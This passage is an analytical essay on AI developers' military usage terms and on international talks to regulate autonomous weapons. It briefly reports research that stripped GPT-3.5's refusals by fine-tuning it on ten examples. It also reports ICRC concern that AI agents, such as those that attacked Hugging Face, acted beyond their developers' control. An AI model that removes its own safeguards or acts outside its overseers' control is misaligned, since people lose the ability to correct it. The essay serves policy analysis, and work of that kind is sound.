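OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards, such as cloud-only deployment and its own classifiers. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his employees. His criticism seems too strong if the classifiers can block requests, because they would then give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. The monitoring on Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. If the Pentagon were mainly worried about a supplier interfering during an operation,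 OpenAI's safeguards should have troubled it more than a sentence in Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon might answer that it trusts a supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses.

Google and xAI have disclosed less about their terms. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and withdrew that promise in February 2025. According to press reports from the first half of 2026, both companies agreed to allow all lawful uses of their AI on classified networks. Google's contract reportedly states that its AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations. If so, Google would have trouble enforcing that statement of intent.

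Some employees of these companies disagreed with the terms. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities.

### What a usage rule can do after delivery

A usage rule is a promise by the customer. How much it restrains the customer depends on where the model runs.

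| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What restrains the user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own cloud | Most requests, if the contract allows it | The contract, the model's training, classifiers and the threat of losing access |
| A classified government network | Little or nothing | The contract and the model's training |
| A drone without a radio link | Nothing during the mission | The same, unless somebody has retrained the model |
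| Any computer, using open weights | Nothing | A licence, and training that the user can undo |

Claude Gov is in the second row. Lin found that its usage policy is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. The company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably learn of a violation only from the press, a whistleblower or the Pentagon itself. By then the attack would be over, and Anthropic could only sue or refuse to supply the next version.

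The promise can still influence what people do. Lawyers and contractors usually follow the terms they have signed, and an officer who doubts an order can point to a written prohibition. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove the two restrictions, which suggests it expected them to matter.

If a developer trains a model to refuse to select human targets, the refusal is part of the model's parameters and works without a communications link. But anyone who holds the parameters can train the model further, which can remove the refusal. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Developers have improved their defences since then. The developer of a closed model can also inspect or reject a customer's training data, but nobody can do this for a model with open weights.

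A licence can do little to prevent military use once a model's weights are public. The terms for Meta's Llama models prohibited such use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take the model back. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

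If Anthropic and every other developer of closed models refused to let their models be used in weapons, companies like Scout AI could still build AI weapons with somewhat less capable open-weight models. The refusal would therefore delay such weapons more than prevent them, and the delay would shrink as open models improved.

A rule covers only the uses it lists, even if everyone obeys it. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare but allowed Claude to support targeting decisions made by people. The strike on the school in Minab would not have broken Anthropic's rule, because people had approved the target.

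## Should autonomous weapons be banned, restricted or left to existing law?

A developer's usage rules bind only its own customers, and an army can usually find another model. Only states can make rules that bind all armies, and they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. They accept that the law of war applies to these weapons but disagree about whether that law is enough. In November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

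### Reviews that armies carry out themselves

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state's reviewers check whether a treaty bans that kind of weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. They also check whether troops can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects, and whether it causes needless suffering.

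Reviewers can judge a new artillery shell largely from its accuracy and the size of its blast. For a drone that picks its own targets, they also need its error rates, which depend on where the army flies it. The classifier described earlier is right about 98 per cent of the time on a road near the front, but only a third of the time among civilian traffic. Careful reviewers would approve such a drone only for particular targets and places, and would examine it again after a major update.

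More than 170 states, including Russia and China, have accepted the duty to review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. Article 36 also does not specify when a software change makes an old weapon count as new.

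The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a second check. The 2023 version requires approval from three senior officials before development of most autonomous weapons starts, and from three again before the weapon enters service. They must be satisfied that tests were realistic, and that the weapon will break off an attack or ask its operator for help if it cannot finish within the intended time and area.

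The senior review has large exemptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone that follows a truck its operator has marked, though the same drone would need the review if it were set to search an area on a map for targets. Supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed craft against incoming weapons are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the legal review is still required.

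The directive is more specific than Article 36 about updates. Testers must check that new software has not damaged safety features, and a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or targets have changed fundamentally. The Pentagon itself decides whether a change is big enough to require that review. In the example of the bus on the evacuation road, the directive would have required the army to test version 2 before flying it.

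It can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. An update was due by 3 September under the presidential memorandum of June 2026, and yearly reviews are to follow. These reviews could keep the procedure current as the technology changes, but they also give every administration a regular opportunity to loosen it.

### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the rest. One ban would cover weapons that target people directly. Whether a soldier may lawfully shoot someone can depend on what that person is doing, such as surrendering, and this is hard to capture in a stored target profile. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to machines making life-and-death decisions.

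This ban covers weapons that search for people, so a drone that hunts howitzers would remain legal even though it would kill their crews. An army might try to evade the ban by listing motorcycles as the target instead of their riders. The ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature would rule out motorcycles, but a rifle is arguably military by nature too, so the drafters would have to decide whether to allow a drone that searches for rifles.

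The other ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or explain. A strict reading would ban every weapon that uses a neural network to recognise targets, because nobody can reliably predict how the network will label a particular truck. A looser reading would only require people to know how often the network is wrong under stated conditions. The ban would then work as a testing standard, and states would have to agree on how much testing is enough.

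ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) quotes the ICRC as saying the matter has become more urgent because AI systems have shown they can act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The evidence comes mainly from software agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, and has little bearing on a small model that detects trucks.

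### The case for existing law

The United States prefers a non-binding document. According to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the country argued in a paper of 4 November that states can revise such a document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. American diplomats also argued that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them well.

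A non-binding document might not be ready much sooner than a binding protocol, because the United States proposed to finish a first version only by the end of 2029. The protocol on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and entered into force in July 1998, less than three years later. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2027 and ratified it at the same pace, it would bind its first members in the second half of 2030. The non-binding document would be easier to revise, though, which is an advantage when the software changes every few months.

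The claim that autonomous weapons could spare civilians is partly sound. A 2018 United States paper for the Geneva talks listed functions that could do this, including munitions that disarm themselves and software that warns commanders of civilians nearby. Few people object to either, and neither requires a weapon to choose its own target. The paper also listed automated target selection, which is the disputed function, and armies have not published the error rates that would support the claim there.

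Russia went further at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its delegate said that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons already have big advantages for complying with the law of war. The Zaporizhzhia strike two months earlier counts against this view, although human pilots have also hit apartment buildings.

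Israel argued in earlier rounds of the talks that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy may help armies follow it. ABC Color names Israel, Russia and the United States among the main obstacles to a binding agreement in November.

China's position is less clear. It supports further work on rules within the convention but abstained when the UN voted on the issue in October. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* quotes the French analyst Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In a 2022 paper, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human controls it at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it attacks indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, because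 even a drone with a working off switch would be exempt.

India told the September meeting that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey does not want the experts' work to become the basis for a binding treaty.

### Rules for AI, and standards for tests

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues think the debate treats too many weapons alike. They propose rules only for autonomous weapons that use modern AI to choose targets or make battlefield decisions, because these can fail in unfamiliar places and escalate a clash in ways that older weapons do not. The rules would not cover the Phalanx gun or most of the other weapons that navies already rely on.

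New rules for a separate category would also miss older seekers that attack anything warm, though these could kill as many civilians as a weapon that uses a neural network. The ICRC's bans cover both because they depend on what a weapon attacks and whether people can predict its effects. But a separate category is useful for problems that only learned software has, such as retraining that fixes one error and introduces another.

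In a 2019 article, Missy Cummings proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", arguing that a person who watches a fast weapon may add little safety. Under her approach, the important human decision comes when testers approve the weapon for a defined use. Unlike the vague term "control", certification gives engineers something to measure.

A shared testing standard also has limits that a ban does not. Showing that a weapon makes fewer than one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements takes about 30,000 engagements without one, and the army that wants the weapon usually runs the tests. A weapon that passed would still be unacceptable to someone who believes a machine should never choose which person to kill. Few people raise that objection to weapons that attack only radars or tanks, and for those a testing standard may do more good than another statement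 of principle.

### From September to November 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a text by consensus. The text describes lethal autonomous weapons and keeps several measures from the 2025 draft, such as limits on targets, duration and area. It also calls for protection against biased data.

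Consensus required major concessions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil regretted the loss of language on reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained. It also objected that the text does not acknowledge an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In a working paper summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC concluded that the experts had agreed on little beyond general principles that already bind states.

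On 29 October, a resolution urging members of the convention to move on to negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The vote took place in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, though some news reports describe it as a vote of the Assembly itself. The Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December.

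The resolution's majority overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries want binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (2026) said more than 70 were ready to use the experts' draft as a basis for negotiation.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on 21 November. States arrived with very different plans for what the experts should do next:

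| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | A document whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

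ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The verb was a compromise. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had refused the word "negotiate". The experts are to set out how the law of war applies to these weapons, consider whether that law needs developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

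Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument "is still open" (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). She has a point, since the experts' previous task was only to collect elements for such a document and they will now write it. But they must again work by consensus, so any state that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028. The conference also failed to agree on its agenda and never formally reviewed how the convention's existing rules are working.

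The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. France has listed some of the remaining work: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission, testing, and how to apply accountability in practice. The United States also wants more time to discuss when armies should review a modified weapon. States that disagree about a treaty could therefore still agree on a rule for reviewing modified weapons, which would help close one of the largest gaps in Article 36.

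### Does the description work?

In September, the United States, Russia and China all accepted the same description of autonomous weapons, which the American delegation praised as flexible and clear. Their agreement weakens the argument, often made by opponents of a treaty, that states cannot regulate these weapons if they cannot define them.

This description defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator's intervention. A weapon does not count if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. The description therefore covers a Harpy waiting for a radar to switch on, but not a drone that follows a marked truck. It probably also covers the Zaporizhzhia drone, although Russia could claim that the drone's operators had chosen the petrol station as the specific target.

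Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers objected in January when the chair put the word "identify" back into the draft, because it could narrow the description of autonomous weapons. A mine triggered by a certain weight selects its victim without identifying anything in the ordinary sense, so a state could argue that the description excludes it. The word makes little difference for drones that recognise objects in camera images.

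A larger difficulty is that the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on a setting. A treaty banning every weapon able to select its own targets might cover any drone with a camera and a decent processor. A treaty regulating how armies use such weapons avoids this problem, but then nobody can establish a violation by inspecting the drone alone.

### Software that changes after the inspection

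Inspectors who counted an army's drones would learn little about what those drones could do a few days later, because a software update can turn terminal guidance into autonomous targeting without any visible change. Even if inspectors could read a model's parameters, they would have trouble judging what it will do.

One partial remedy is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash completely. An army could deposit the hash of each approved version of its drone software with an independent body. After an attack, investigators who recovered the drone's software could compute its hash and check whether the army had flown the approved version. Nobody can tell from the hash how the software behaves, which protects military secrets but also means that software with a matching hash could still behave very badly.

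Exceptions to a ban are also risky because software is easy to copy. Acheson describes a clause in the January draft that would have let states keep prohibited autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair took the idea from the treaty banning cluster munitions. The exception is fairly safe for those munitions, because an army that keeps 50 for training still has only 50, but an army that keeps a prohibited program on one drone can install it on thousands within hours.

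These are serious objections to a treaty that depends on inspections, but much of the law of war works without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers, which has 111 parties including the United States, Russia and China, has no inspectors. States seem to have kept to it partly because lasers that blind soldiers offer little military advantage. Autonomous targeting offers a large advantage when the enemy jams radio links, so a state would have more reason to cheat and to suspect its rivals of cheating.

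Some violations would still leave evidence. Ukrainian investigators had no right to inspect Russian factories, yet they found a list of target types in a recovered drone. Rules on what a weapon may attack are easier to check this way than rules on how much human judgement went into an attack, because the judgement leaves no trace in the wreckage. This is a reason to prefer the ICRC's limits on targets to a general duty to keep human control, although encryption could hide the evidence in future.

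### The landmine treaty as a way around consensus

Singapore also hopes for binding rules but told the September meeting that a treaty without the states that develop and operate these weapons would hardly be effective. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is the best test of that claim. It is also a close precedent, since a mine that explodes when someone steps on it meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

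In May 1996, members of the CCW agreed only to tighten their rules on mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months and sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the result. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The United States stayed out after failing to get an exception for Korea, and Russia and China did not join either.

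Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several wars also contributed. The United States hardly used such mines for decades, even though it stayed outside the treaty. A treaty can therefore influence states that reject it, by making a weapon disreputable and shrinking the market for it.

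The mine ban treaty has held up less well where members fear an invasion. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to the Ukrainians. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They wanted the option of defending themselves with mines, which Russia had never given up.

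A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain than the ban on anti-personnel mines. An army without mines has other ways to slow down infantry, but an army whose drones need a radio link may lose most of them to jamming. Mines had also injured tens of thousands of civilians before governments acted, whereas self-targeting drones have few documented victims. A ban limited to weapons that target people would still let its members defend themselves against missiles, drones and tanks. But they would give up something militarily useful, because both sides in Ukraine use drones to hunt individual soldiers.

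Supporters of a treaty have several ways to avoid a veto. Stop Killer Robots and Panama have both raised Article 8 of the CCW, under which any member may propose a new protocol and a majority can call a conference to discuss it. That conference might still insist on consensus, as the convention's meetings traditionally do. A group of willing states could also negotiate separately, as they did over mines. The convention has failed to reach consensus before. At its 2006 review conference, Austria's delegate regretted that five years of work had produced no protocol on anti-vehicle mines, according to a United Nations record. The same conference could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway started talks elsewhere, and states signed that ban two years later.

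The General Assembly offers a middle course because it can adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013, Iran, Syria and North Korea blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Within a week, the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but renounced it in 2019.

A vote like the one in October would be more than enough to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons this way. But that resolution called for negotiations within the CCW, and some states that want a clear negotiating mandate also want to keep the talks there. South Africa warned at the September meeting against moving them elsewhere, because splitting the talks could deepen divisions between states.
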